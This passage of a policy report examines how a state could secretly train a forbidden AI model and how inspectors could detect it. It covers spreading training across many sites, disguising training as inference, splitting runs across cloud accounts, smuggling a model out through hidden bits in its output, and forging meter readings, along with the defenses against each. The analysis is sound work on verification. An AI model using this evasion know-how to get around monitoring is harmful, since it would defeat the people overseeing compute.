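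*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a MIRI study, reports that the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing. An earlier run, INTELLECT-1, trained a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 112 H100s at 14 sites. Its sites alternated between working independently for about 38 minutes and exchanging updates for 7 minutes, so they were computing about 84% of the time.

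These percentages don't include any loss in the quality of learning, which is harder to measure. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. LLM360 K2, a model of similar size trained in one place on slightly more data, scored 65.5% but did better on four of the other six tests. The two models were trained on different data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of spreading out the chips. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model also trained over the internet, did much worse, scoring 24.2% on MMLU, about the same as random guessing.

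Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, almost half the amount at which the MIRI draft would ban new training. The project was public, and its participants exchanged updates through a commercial storage service. A hidden project would have to build a private equivalent.

### How far it could scale

Epoch AI finds that the computing used in training runs conducted over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for the most advanced models. At the end of 2025, the largest internet runs still used only about a thousandth of the computing used to train the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued.

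Epoch expects chip supply to limit training over the internet before bandwidth does. It estimates what volunteers might provide partly from Folding@home, a project in which people lent their computers for protein research. At its peak speed, that network could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch also considers Bitcoin equipment, which is worth roughly $30 billion. The same sum would buy enough AI hardware to perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch concludes that frontier training over the internet is technically feasible, but that independent developers are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

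A state could train a model across many small sites without volunteers if it had enough hidden computing power and accepted that spreading chips out wastes some of it. According to Epoch, the experiments in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) imply that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued to 10,000 sites, the project would need about six times as much computing power as a single data center would for the same result.

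### A few large sites on private fiber

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link a few data centers from communities that train models over the internet. A hidden state project could resemble either.

With private fiber, a developer can link distant sites without reducing how often they exchange updates. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical network of 23 data centers in the eastern United States, with 4,800 kilometers of cable and 10 gigawatts of power. The sites would exchange a full update at every step, which would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. Connecting the sites would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building them. Companies have already split training across sites on a smaller scale. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings,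 and in 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

Epoch was looking for a way around power shortages, and each of its sites would draw at least 300 megawatts, so satellites could easily find them. But smaller sites could use the same technology. A single pair of fibers in Epoch's design carries about 51 terabits per second and could transmit the 1,600-gigabit update in 0.03 seconds. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 5,000 chips that could join others in a large run. Twenty such groups would have 100,000 chips, and each group would draw around 7.5 megawatts if the chips were H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten expect outside observers to find most facilities only above a larger size than this.

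Fiber connections might expose these sites, since few small factories or offices need many terabits per second. Laying new cable requires digging, and Epoch puts the cost of underground installation in the United States at about $53,000 per kilometer. A government that controls its telephone companies might already have suitable cables, and most of the evidence would then be in records it also controls.

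### Thousands of small sites on the internet

Rahman models the opposite extreme, in which no site has more computing power than 16 H100s and every site uses a 100-megabit connection. He assumes that inspectors are actively searching, and asks what a developer could train within about two years. The table gives his cheapest configurations for four targets. The last column shows how much computing a single, well-designed data center would need to produce an equally good model.

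| Training FLOP after losses from spreading | Sites | Hardware cost | Computing left after those losses | Equivalent FLOP in one data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | $441 million | 15% | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The training run in the first row would break the MIRI ban on new training, and the other targets reach or exceed the thresholds in EU and Californian law. From the second row to the fourth, the hardware cost grows about 120-fold, but the useful result in the last column grows only about threefold. This is because a small site has too little memory for a very large model, so the project trains one that is too small for the amount of computing used. Rahman considers the measure in the last column too harsh in milder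 cases, because developers often train small models for longer to make them cheaper to run.

For a training run of 10^25 FLOP, Rahman estimates that spreading out the chips makes the hardware about three times as expensive as in a single cluster. The cost would be $34 million at average Chinese internet speeds, $13 million at 1 gigabit per second, and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits per second. The signal delay caused by distance between sites hardly matters, because sending an update takes far longer than a message's round trip.

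These results come from a model, and nobody has tested them at this scale. Rahman based the main efficiency figures on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 sites, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more sites. The rows with a few dozen sites are therefore much more reliable than the row with thousands.

The time allowed also matters. A very long run eventually stops making sense, because a project that starts later with better chips and methods can overtake it. Rahman uses an earlier formula for this limit:

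longest useful run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of spending)

At current growth rates, the limit is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes a treaty would slow all three growth rates, which extends the limit to 740 days. If the developer with two sites had only six months, it would reach about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and would need at least three times as many sites to break the ban.

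### Why small clusters matter under a strict limit

A state may not even need several sites. At 40% utilization, 100 H100s perform 4 × 10^16 FLOP per second, so the time they need to reach the MIRI ban is:

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^16) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 290 days

If an agreement exempted every cluster of up to 100 H100s, one exempt cluster could break the ban within a year. Ten working together could do it in 29 days at perfect efficiency, or 58 days at half efficiency. These operations are well below the scale that much verification research addresses. Baker and colleagues, for example, designed their six layers to oversee projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

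The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore limits unregistered clusters to only 16 H100s, measured by memory as well as computing power. It counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same building, have links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. An unregistered cluster over the limit would still be illegal if it were spread across a country, but inspectors would have to discover that its sites were working together.

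Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP at 50% utilization, using less precise 8-bit numbers. The earlier figure of almost five years assumed 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization. They consider two years too slow to be practical for one small cluster. Two clusters could halve the time, though, so the rule makes cheating harder but still possible.

The 1,280-gigabyte memory limit closes a gap that Rahman identified. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips are together slightly slower than 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, so they can hold much larger models. Rahman estimates that the limit would force a hidden project to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality and would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by about half.

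### What registration would cost innocent owners

The rule would rarely affect hobbyists, because few own $500,000 worth of chips. Rahman notes that research workstations with four to eight chips would also stay below the limit. But three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed it, and many universities, hospitals and small companies could have good reasons to own that many.

Under the draft, governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters and would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would need approval to move chips, and broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction. Some owners would have to move their hardware into a larger data center and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too burdensome because many customers already rent remote computing. Moving would be a bigger burden for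 a hospital that wants to keep patient data in its own building, or a laboratory whose instruments send data directly to its computers.

Inspectors would also have many more sites to register and occasionally visit. If just 1% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count were in clusters of 50, there would be about 4,000 extra sites. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how easily authorities could find sites with 1,000 chips, and that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They still suggest the limit might have to fall to eight H100s.

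*The Closing Window* (2026) lists several responses if distributed training improves further. Governments could lower the limit on unmonitored clusters, but this would make tracking more difficult and intrusive. They could ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent adversary might evade this. They could also have intelligence agencies do the searching, which would spare innocent owners most of the paperwork but might be hard for other countries to verify.

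### More sites mean more people

Small sites are much less visible from outside. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip assumed for the 100,000-chip example, a site with 16 H100s would draw about 24 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American homes. Its internet traffic could also look ordinary. Rahman estimates that training runs above 10^25 FLOP would need less than 40 megabits per second at each site, within the range of a typical American household connection. The sites could also encrypt the traffic and vary its timing, so he expects traffic monitoring to be of very little use.

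The disadvantage is the number of sites. Dividing 100,000 H100s into groups of 16 would require 6,250 rooms, each with a power supply, an internet connection, cooling, a lease or owner, and someone with a key. Hardware failures would interrupt a cluster of this size about every half hour. With the hardware spread across thousands of rooms, technicians would have to travel to any failure that software could not fix. Any of these people might reveal the project, and even a small risk of exposure at each site adds up over thousands of sites.

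Finding one site might also lead inspectors to others, since it could contain software, addresses and purchase records. But finding 16 chips in an office would prove little if the agreement allowed that many, and Rahman cautions that inspectors might be unable to show that the chips belonged to a larger project. He recommends inspecting all suspected sites at the same time, because newer training methods can continue after losing some sites.

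Rahman's ratings suggest that the extra staff would be a bigger problem for a private group than for a state. He rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private developers but low against states, because a foreign program cannot easily reach or protect people inside a state operation. He rates short-notice inspections, a memory limit, and a chip register with location checks as "medium" against states. The register is particularly useful against a scattered project, which needs more chips for the same result. The 625-site configuration has hardware equal to nearly 10,000 H100s, but at 15% efficiency it does about as much useful work as 1,500 in one building.

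For a state with a limited hidden stock of chips, the computing lost by spreading training across thousands of rooms is a strong reason to choose a few medium-sized sites with fast links instead. Tiny sites make more sense for a small violation, which needs only a handful of them and loses little computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the possibility that, if distributed training keeps scaling, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training physically. Rahman's figures suggest that this is already a serious problem for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but much less so for a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

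### Reinforcement learning splits more easily

Pretraining, the first and longest phase of learning from text, is the hardest part of training to spread across sites. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which can be done at separate sites that don't exchange updates with one another.

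Each site can download a recent copy of the model, work alone and send back text. At four bytes per token, an attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, one five-millionth the size of the 200-gigabyte update in the earlier example. The sites still need new copies of the model, but these can be several steps out of date. Downloading a model with 32 billion parameters at 2 bytes each would take about 85 minutes at 100 megabits per second.

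INTELLECT-2, the largest decentralized run of this type that Epoch had found by the end of 2025, trained a 32-billion-parameter model with more than 800 separate contributors. Generating the model's attempts at problems took four times as much computing as updating the model. If a hidden project had the same ratio, it could keep a fifth of its computing power in one place and spread the rest across many small sites.

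A state could also skip pretraining by starting with a published model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Their draft therefore sets a lower limit for further training of existing models. This limit is harder to enforce than one on pretraining because further training is easier to divide among sites, and a site where a model generates attempts at training tasks looks much like one where it answers customers' questions.

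### China's planned computing network

Large networks of connected data centers may soon be common, which would make a secret one harder to spot. In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that Chinese agencies were drafting a five-year plan for computing hubs across the country. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centers and make sure they were connected. The government hopes to link the country's scattered facilities into one network by 2028. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the plan was at an early stage and could change.

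The plan is meant to give companies and public services better access to computing, and nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests an intention to hide anything. American companies are building similar links. Microsoft, for example, wants to connect data centers in different regions for large training runs.

Any country with such a network would nevertheless have good cover for a distributed project, because heavy traffic between distant data centers would be routine and an undeclared site could pass for another customer. An agreement could reduce this cover by requiring network operators to list every high-capacity connection and the building at each end. Inspectors could then compare the list with the declared sites and ask to visit any undeclared building.

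## Hidden training inside declared data centers

A state with large declared data centers can train a forbidden model in them and log the work as something else, such as answering customers' questions, forecasting the weather or simulating a chemical reaction. The building and its contents match the declaration, so inspectors can't detect the training from satellite images or chip counts and have to work out what the chips are doing.

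Forbidden training can be a small share of the work in declared data centers. If a state declares one million H100e, training on 1% of them for 100 days could reach 35 times the MIRI draft's limit on new training.

### How training differs from other work

Training, inference and scientific computing leave different traces. The table shows typical patterns. Reinforcement learning (RL) has its own column because it mixes training and inference.

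| | Pretraining | Serving customers | Physics or weather simulation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | High for weeks, with brief dips that all chips share | Follows customer demand, unless other work fills the quiet hours | Varies with the job | A mixture of the two AI patterns |
| Network traffic | Heavy and regular between chips, very little to the outside | Mostly within small groups of chips, plus messages to and from customers | Mostly between chips that simulate neighboring regions | Text from the model's attempts, plus new copies of the model |
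| Memory | About 16 bytes per parameter, plus intermediate results | 1 or 2 bytes per parameter, plus current conversations | Depends on the size and detail of the simulation | High on chips that update the model, low on the others |
| Precision | Mostly 16-bit or 8-bit numbers | 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit | Mostly 64-bit or 32-bit | As in pretraining and inference |
| Duration | Weeks to months | Seconds per request, in a service that never stops | Hours to weeks | Days to months |

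In pretraining, all the chips finish a step, exchange updates and start the next step together, so the whole cluster's power draw dips and recovers with each step. Training also takes more memory than answering questions, because the chips store several extra numbers for every parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 1.6 terabytes during training, enough to fill the memory of 20 H100s. When the same model only answers questions, it takes up 200 gigabytes, at 2 bytes per parameter, and fits on three H100s.

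Conventional simulations can be distinguished from AI training mainly by their numerical precision. Rounding errors can grow over thousands of steps, so many simulations use 64-bit numbers, which an H100 processes roughly 15 times more slowly than 16-bit ones. A state that claimed to run such simulations on 50,000 AI chips would have to explain why it hadn't bought more suitable hardware. But some weather services now make forecasts with AI models, and training these looks much like training any other kind.

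Reinforcement learning (RL) is the kind of training that overlaps most with lawful work, because generating attempts at problems is a form of inference. A site that only generates these attempts has the memory use and precision of a commercial service, and a power meter can't show whether its text goes to a customer or to a training program. Serving ordinary customers can also produce training data. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of an AI company that uses 2% of its computing to do both.

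### Classifying work from outside measurements

Software can learn to recognize these patterns from labeled examples, and researchers have tried this on records from cloud providers and a computing cluster at MIT. According to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), such records are not representative of the largest AI training runs, so inspectors could not use a high score on them to estimate how often a classifier would be wrong at a site with 100,000 chips. Rahman's simulation of training on scattered hardware can't supply that error rate, because it estimates what the hardware could train, not whether a classifier would recognize the work. An operator who knows which measurements matter can also change some of them by accepting slower computation, so results from honest users may not hold for a cheating state.

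Even a good classifier would produce many false alarms, because nearly all large jobs are innocent. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of forbidden jobs and wrongly flags 2% of innocent ones. If inspectors run it on 10,000 jobs, ten of them forbidden, it will flag nine of the ten and about 200 innocent jobs. Inspectors would have to examine about 23 jobs for every violation they found. That may be acceptable if the second check is quick, but classification alone would not justify accusing anyone.

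### Training split among cloud accounts

A cheating customer could also divide a forbidden run among several cloud accounts, so that each job stays below the reporting limit. Seferis and Fist compare this to splitting a bank deposit to avoid a report. One account can train a model partway and pass it to the next, or several accounts can train copies at the same time and exchange updates. Seferis and Fist propose rules to catch both schemes, along with training that a customer disguises as other work. They argue from stated assumptions and did not test the rules on real jobs. The rules work roughly like this:

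1. The provider asks customers what each job is for. If they declare training, it counts as training.
2. For every other job, the provider compares the total operations, the speed and the bandwidth between servers with three thresholds. A job that reaches all three counts as training, and a job that reaches one or two counts as possible training.
3. The provider adds up each customer's suspect jobs, including jobs that follow one another and jobs that exchange a lot of data while running side by side.
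4. If the combined total or the combined speed is too high, inspectors take a closer look.

For a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest examining single jobs from 10^24 upward. They would set the speed threshold so low that a run below it would take three to four years, by which time the rest of the field would have moved on. For three years, or about 9.5 × 10^7 seconds:

10^26 ÷ (9.5 × 10^7) ≈ 10^18 FLOP per second

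About 2,600 H100s reach that speed at 40% utilization. With the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24, the same rule would make every job on more than about 26 H100s suspect, including many ordinary commercial ones.

The paper's most persuasive argument is that a customer can add fake activity to a training run but can't remove the operations, speed and bandwidth that training needs, so a disguised run still crosses the thresholds. However, any large inference service crosses them too. The rules can therefore exclude jobs that are too small to matter, but they can't distinguish forbidden training from lawful inference of the same size.

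Seferis and Fist say their rules would fail in one case, when the separate parts of a training run exchange almost no data. They thought that even a thousandfold reduction in traffic would leave enough to detect, and that nobody had shown low-communication training to work at large scale. Newer methods leave less traffic to detect. With Covenant-72B's update size and schedule, the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would exchange about 20 terabytes over the whole run instead of 47 petabytes, a reduction of more than 2,000-fold.

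The rules also assume that there are fewer than ten capable cloud providers and that all of them know their customers and share records. This approach could detect a state that rents chips from cooperative companies abroad, but not one that trains in its own data centers, where the operator who supplies the measurements may be part of the hidden project.

### Logs and random checks

Inspectors can instead require the state to report everything its chips did, and then check the report. Dean and Larsen describe a log of this kind for AI companies. Each entry records a job's chip-hours, chip type, time and user. Depending on the kind of job, it also records the model, the code and data, and whether the results feed into training. If a research job started other jobs, its entry links to them so that an auditor can follow the chain of work.

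A state could write a false log, so inspectors need evidence that the state can't revise later. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes recording a cryptographic commitment, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the data that moves through the site. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the data, but changing even one character of the data would produce a different fingerprint. The state keeps the data. Inspectors later choose entries at random, and the state has to feed the original data for those entries into a secure computer that both sides have examined.

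That computer then reruns the work, a check called recomputation. If the log shows a model answering certain questions, running the same model on the same questions should give the same answers. If the chips were training another model instead, the rerun won't match the recorded traffic.

Inspectors don't have to rerun everything. If they choose entries at random, and each check reliably recognizes a false entry:

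chance of missing every false entry = (1 − false share)^(number of checks)

If 1% of log entries are false, 300 checks have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing all of them. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry is about 3 divided by the share of entries that are false. If 0.1% are false, inspectors need about 3,000 checks.

The number of checks needed depends on how small a training run the agreement prohibits. One million H100e perform about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would be 0.03% of their work. Finding it with 95% probability would take more than 10,000 checks. That is still feasible if each check covers a single chip-hour, because the site runs 2.4 billion chip-hours in that time.

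Inspectors must draw the sample in proportion to chip-hours, because a cheating state could otherwise hide one enormous false job among millions of tiny honest ones. Each check must also be reliable. If a check recognizes a false entry only half the time, the chance of missing a 1% violation in 300 checks rises from 5% to 22%.

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the research that they say does not make AI more capable. If 10% of those projects were mislabeled, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% were mislabeled, the chance would be only 26%. In either case, a reader would still have to recognize the mislabeled project from its description.

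### Work missing from the log

A log could pass every random check and still leave out a forbidden training run, because inspectors can only draw entries that exist. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a developer could get around nearly every restriction on AI research, short of switching the chips off, by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody effectively monitors. Monitors therefore have to account for all such computers.

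The solution is to compare the log with the total time that the chips could have worked:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − logged chip-hours − confirmed idle time

A site with 100,000 H100s can run them for a total of 240 million chip-hours in 100 days. If the log accounts for 228 million and the chips were idle for 2 million, inspectors have to ask how the other 10 million were used. That equals about 4,200 chips running for the whole period, enough for 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

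Idle time is the weak term in this equation because a state could report chips as idle while secretly using them for training. Some chips are normally idle because they are under repair, kept as spares, or in a new rack that has not yet entered service. Dean and Larsen's example company reports 7% of its computing as idle. At the 100,000-chip site, that would be 7,000 chips for 100 days, which could perform 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP of secret training. An H100 uses about 600 watts more at full power than when idle, so the secret work would add around 4 megawatts to a site that draws about 150. An accurate meter could register the extra 3%, but normal variation in the declared work might be just as large. Meters on individual racks would make the extra power use easier to detect.

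The state could also hide the chip time used for secret training by exaggerating how long legitimate jobs took. Inspectors therefore have to time the jobs they rerun as well as compare the results. If the state reported 1,000 chip-hours for a job and the rerun takes 700 on the same kind of chip, it has to explain the other 300. Some of these gaps will come from inefficient software, and inspectors would need experience with many compliant sites to know how large a gap is normal.

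This accounting works only for chips that inspectors have counted. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster as evidence of what it did, but explicitly leaves undeclared computers to other methods. A complete log of a declared site would not rule out a secret site elsewhere.

### Network taps

Recomputation needs a trustworthy record of what went in and out of the chips. A network tap intercepts this traffic, either between the chips and their users or between servers. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) explains that taps have to intercept all or almost all communication to be effective. If a state could send data around the taps, it could train a model without leaving a record, so the taps also have to resist tampering.

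Some hidden data could still leave in ordinary traffic, for instance in the exact wording of answers to supposed customers. Recomputation limits this but does not always reproduce an answer exactly, because models often choose words partly at random and chips can round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how well an approved computation predicts each token of the output, since better predictions leave less room for a hidden message.

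Recomputing a site's output can greatly slow the smuggling of a model. Suppose a site sends out 10 million tokens per second and each token can carry 16 bits of hidden information. Without checks, the site could smuggle out a 200-gigabyte model in less than three hours. If recomputation left only 0.01 bits per token unexplained, the same transfer would take about 185 days. These rates are illustrative, and the real ones would depend on how closely the inspectors' hardware could reproduce the output of the state's hardware.

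*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that recomputing outputs could reduce the capacity for hidden messages to below 0.01%. This would keep a developer from secretly exporting the attempts a model generates for reinforcement learning, the kind of training that most resembles lawful inference. The author guesses that governments would need about a year to install such measures. Developers might then need at least another year to invent training methods that avoid them, unless AI systems greatly speed up the research.

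### Bandwidth limits and memory wipes

Inspectors could also restrict what the hardware can do, so that they have less work to check. One way is to use the slow links that Scher and Thiergart suggest between groups of 128 chips. At 10 megabits per second, a group could send out about 300,000 tokens of text every second, which is plenty for a chatbot, but exchanging a full 200-gigabyte training update would take 44 hours.

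Bandwidth limits do much less to prevent small violations. One group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 226 days without exchanging data with other groups. Low-communication training would also let several groups work together over fairly slow links. Tight limits would also interfere with commercial use, because customers who send video to a model need fast incoming connections.

Memory wipes address the first of these problems. At set intervals, the operator clears the chips and reloads an approved model. Any partly trained model is lost unless the group has already sent it elsewhere. The 1.6 terabytes of training data for a 100-billion-parameter model would take about 15 days to send at 10 megabits per second, so a daily wipe would destroy the model first. The group could send out a much smaller model in time. Inspectors would have to choose the wipe interval and the speed limit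 together, based on the size of model the agreement restricts.

Inspectors also need to confirm the wipe. They could fill the memory with random data and then ask for all of it back, since a chip that can return all the data has no room left for a hidden model. The test would have to include disks and any other storage the chips can reach. For an honest operator, the main drawback is the time the chips spend out of service.

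### How accurate an audit could be

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen estimated how accurate an audit of AI companies could be. In their basic procedure, a company logs its work, classifies it and publishes totals for an auditor to verify. They say this procedure would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures, even if the company were under strong pressure to cheat. No one has tested this estimate in a real audit.

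The estimate assumes that the company cooperates by logging all its computing and admitting an independent auditor. Dean and Larsen also recommend publishing the results through a channel where false statements carry penalties, such as financial disclosures. Executives might still lie, and employees might run projects without the leadership's knowledge. The company might also use outside computers or describe forbidden research as something harmless. A state is harder to deter than a company because it writes its own laws and can protect the people who falsify a log.

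Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule. Dean and Larsen want companies to move computing away from research that makes AI more capable. In their example, this research falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, and an error of 6 percentage points would not hide a failure to make that change. The same error would be too large for enforcing a ban. If it let a state use 6% of one million H100e, or 60,000, without detection, the state could perform 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, about 200 times the MIRI limit.

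### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

The strongest checks require the most sensitive information. Rerunning a job requires the model, the code and the input data. A company's model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and a rival that stole it could use it immediately. The inputs can include medical records, legal documents and private conversations. Some customers have contracts that forbid the provider from keeping their data. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, the log contains no transcripts for these customers, so inspectors can't rerun their conversations later.

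Military work is even harder to monitor. A government won't show a rival which satellite photographs its models analyze or what they look for. Even a log that omits the content of the work could reveal secrets, since a sudden rise in chip-hours at a military site might mean that an operation is near. The simplest answer is to exempt such sites, but then inspectors could check little more than the number of chips in them. A state with one million H100e that exempted 5% of them could perform 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP on the exempt chips in 100 days.

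The main technical answer is to have a secure computer process the secret information and give the inspectors only the result. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a design in which this result has a format both sides agreed in advance, such as whether the rerun matched. The state has to trust that nothing else gets out, and the inspectors have to trust the result. The design relies on repeated computations, cross-checks and physical monitoring so that neither side has to trust the other's equipment without evidence. Harack and colleagues similarly propose a data center that both sides verify, and simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware in the data centers under inspection.

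A second answer is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. In November 2026, Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released FlashProve, a prototype that proves a particular model produced a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes, and another computer can check it in about 17 seconds.

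Producing proofs with FlashProve takes about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load in the tests. A large service could not prove every reply, but proving a random 0.1% of them would add only about 7% to its computing. Anthropic cautions that the published protocol, the formally verified version and the working code may not match exactly. A proof that one reply came from an approved model also does not show what the same chips did an hour later, so inspectors would still need to account for the chip-hours.

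Proofs for training are less advanced. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) write that rules based on training compute currently depend on self-reporting because no technical method for verifying training exists. They argue that zero-knowledge proofs could provide one.

### What is ready in late 2026

Published assessments differ on whether verification tools are ready, partly because they assume different amounts of trust. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that it is possible, now or in the near future, to verify how much computing a developer uses and how the developer divides it between training and inference. But the methods it lists include human audits, which need access and some trust. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert,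 concludes that the technical tools for verifying a treaty are not ready to deploy. Most designs for use between rival states are still working papers and prototypes. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss recomputation, zero-knowledge proofs, sensors and related methods, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that governments don't need to wait for this technology. It proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Auditors who can read the code, question the staff and track the chip-hours could probably detect a large mislabeled run without any new hardware. But they would also see nearly everything that the technical designs try to protect. Companies might accept this under government pressure, but it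 is hard to imagine either country opening its military data centers in the same way.

If neither technology nor auditors can show what the chips are doing, governments can still turn them off. David (in Somerville) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting down data centers and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stay shut. Mislabeling a training run would then be useless, because inspectors would treat any large power draw at a closed site as a violation. Everyone who relies on those data centers for lawful work would lose access until verification tools were good enough for the sites to reopen.

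## Forged and manipulated monitoring signals

Power meters, network taps and chip logs help inspectors only if the readings are true. A state can hide a true signal by burying a data center, or supply a false one by altering a power meter. The false signal can be worse because inspectors may take it as proof of compliance, whereas inspectors who find nothing know they may have missed something. But forgery is also riskier for the state, because a meter rewired to show low readings is hard to explain away, while a gap in a record can have an innocent cause.

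### From the sensor to the analyst

If a state reports a rack of 32 H100s at a declared site as idle but trains a model on it, the chips draw about 19 kilowatts more than they would at idle. A power meter on the rack would record the difference, so to conceal it the state has to introduce an error somewhere between the rack and the analyst's screen.

| Point in the chain | How a false result could arise | Main defense |
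|---|---|---|
| Object measured | The forbidden work runs on a rack that has no meter | A full inventory, seals and surprise visits |
| Sensor | Someone adjusts or replaces the meter | A tamper-evident enclosure and a second sensor of another type |
| Signing key | Someone copies the key and signs invented readings | An enclosure that erases the key when opened |
| Transmission | Someone blocks a reading or sends an old one again | Random challenges and a fixed reporting schedule |
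| Record | Someone edits or deletes stored readings | Cryptographic commitments, with copies on both sides |
| Analysis | Someone changes the software that looks for violations | Both sides run the same published program on their own computers |

A tamper-evident enclosure is a case that nobody can open and close again without leaving a mark. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* suggests setting a device's electronics in clear resin full of reflective particles. Auditors record where the particles are, and anyone who cut into the resin would have to put thousands of them back in the same places to hide the tampering.

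The meter also signs each reading with a secret key, so that inspectors can tell if someone changed the reading on its way to them. A signature alone doesn't show when the meter took the reading, so a state could record a quiet week and send it again during a training run. Inspectors can prevent this by sending the meter a new random number to include in its next signed reading, because an old recording won't contain that number. They can also test the whole chain by asking the operator to run a known job at a random time and checking that the reported power rises by the expected amount.

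None of this helps if the meter itself is wrong, so inspectors need other measurements that should agree with it:

sum of rack readings + known losses = reading on the building's main supply

A state that falsifies the rack meters also has to falsify the main meter, and perhaps the readings of cooling water flow. Suppose it has a 30% chance of fooling each of three sensors without leaving evidence. If the sensors are independent, its chance of fooling all three is 2.7%. If they all rely on one set of keys that the state has stolen, the chance may be close to 100%. Independence therefore matters more than the number of sensors. Baker and colleagues base three of their six layers of verification on hardware and the other three on people, and a flaw in a chip's security wouldn't affect an interview with a technician.

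Having fewer devices to protect also helps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* proposes that inspectors record only the traffic entering and leaving a whole cluster. They can guard those few links much more closely than 100,000 chips, but they see less of what happens inside the cluster.

### Trusting a device that either side might have altered

Whoever supplies the monitoring device could build in a secret function. If the inspected state supplies it, the device might report compliance regardless of what the chips are doing. If the inspecting side supplies it, the device might copy military secrets, shut down the data center in a crisis, or report a violation that didn't happen. Both governments therefore need to examine the device, and each needs to be sure that the other didn't change it afterward.

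Random selection solves much of this problem. Suppose the inspecting side brings ten identical meters, and the inspected state picks one at random to install and takes the other nine apart. If the inspecting side altered one meter, that meter has a 10% chance of being installed and a 90% chance of being taken apart. Altering all ten guarantees that an altered meter is installed, but it also gives the inspected state nine altered meters as evidence. The method works only if the inspected state can recognize an alteration.

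Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply the same idea to mass production. They suggest sending chips from each production line to randomly chosen testing centers and giving every customer a random mix of devices, so that nobody can arrange to buy a compromised batch. They would also test about one finished device in 1,000 thoroughly. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of testing at least one of them would be:

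1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

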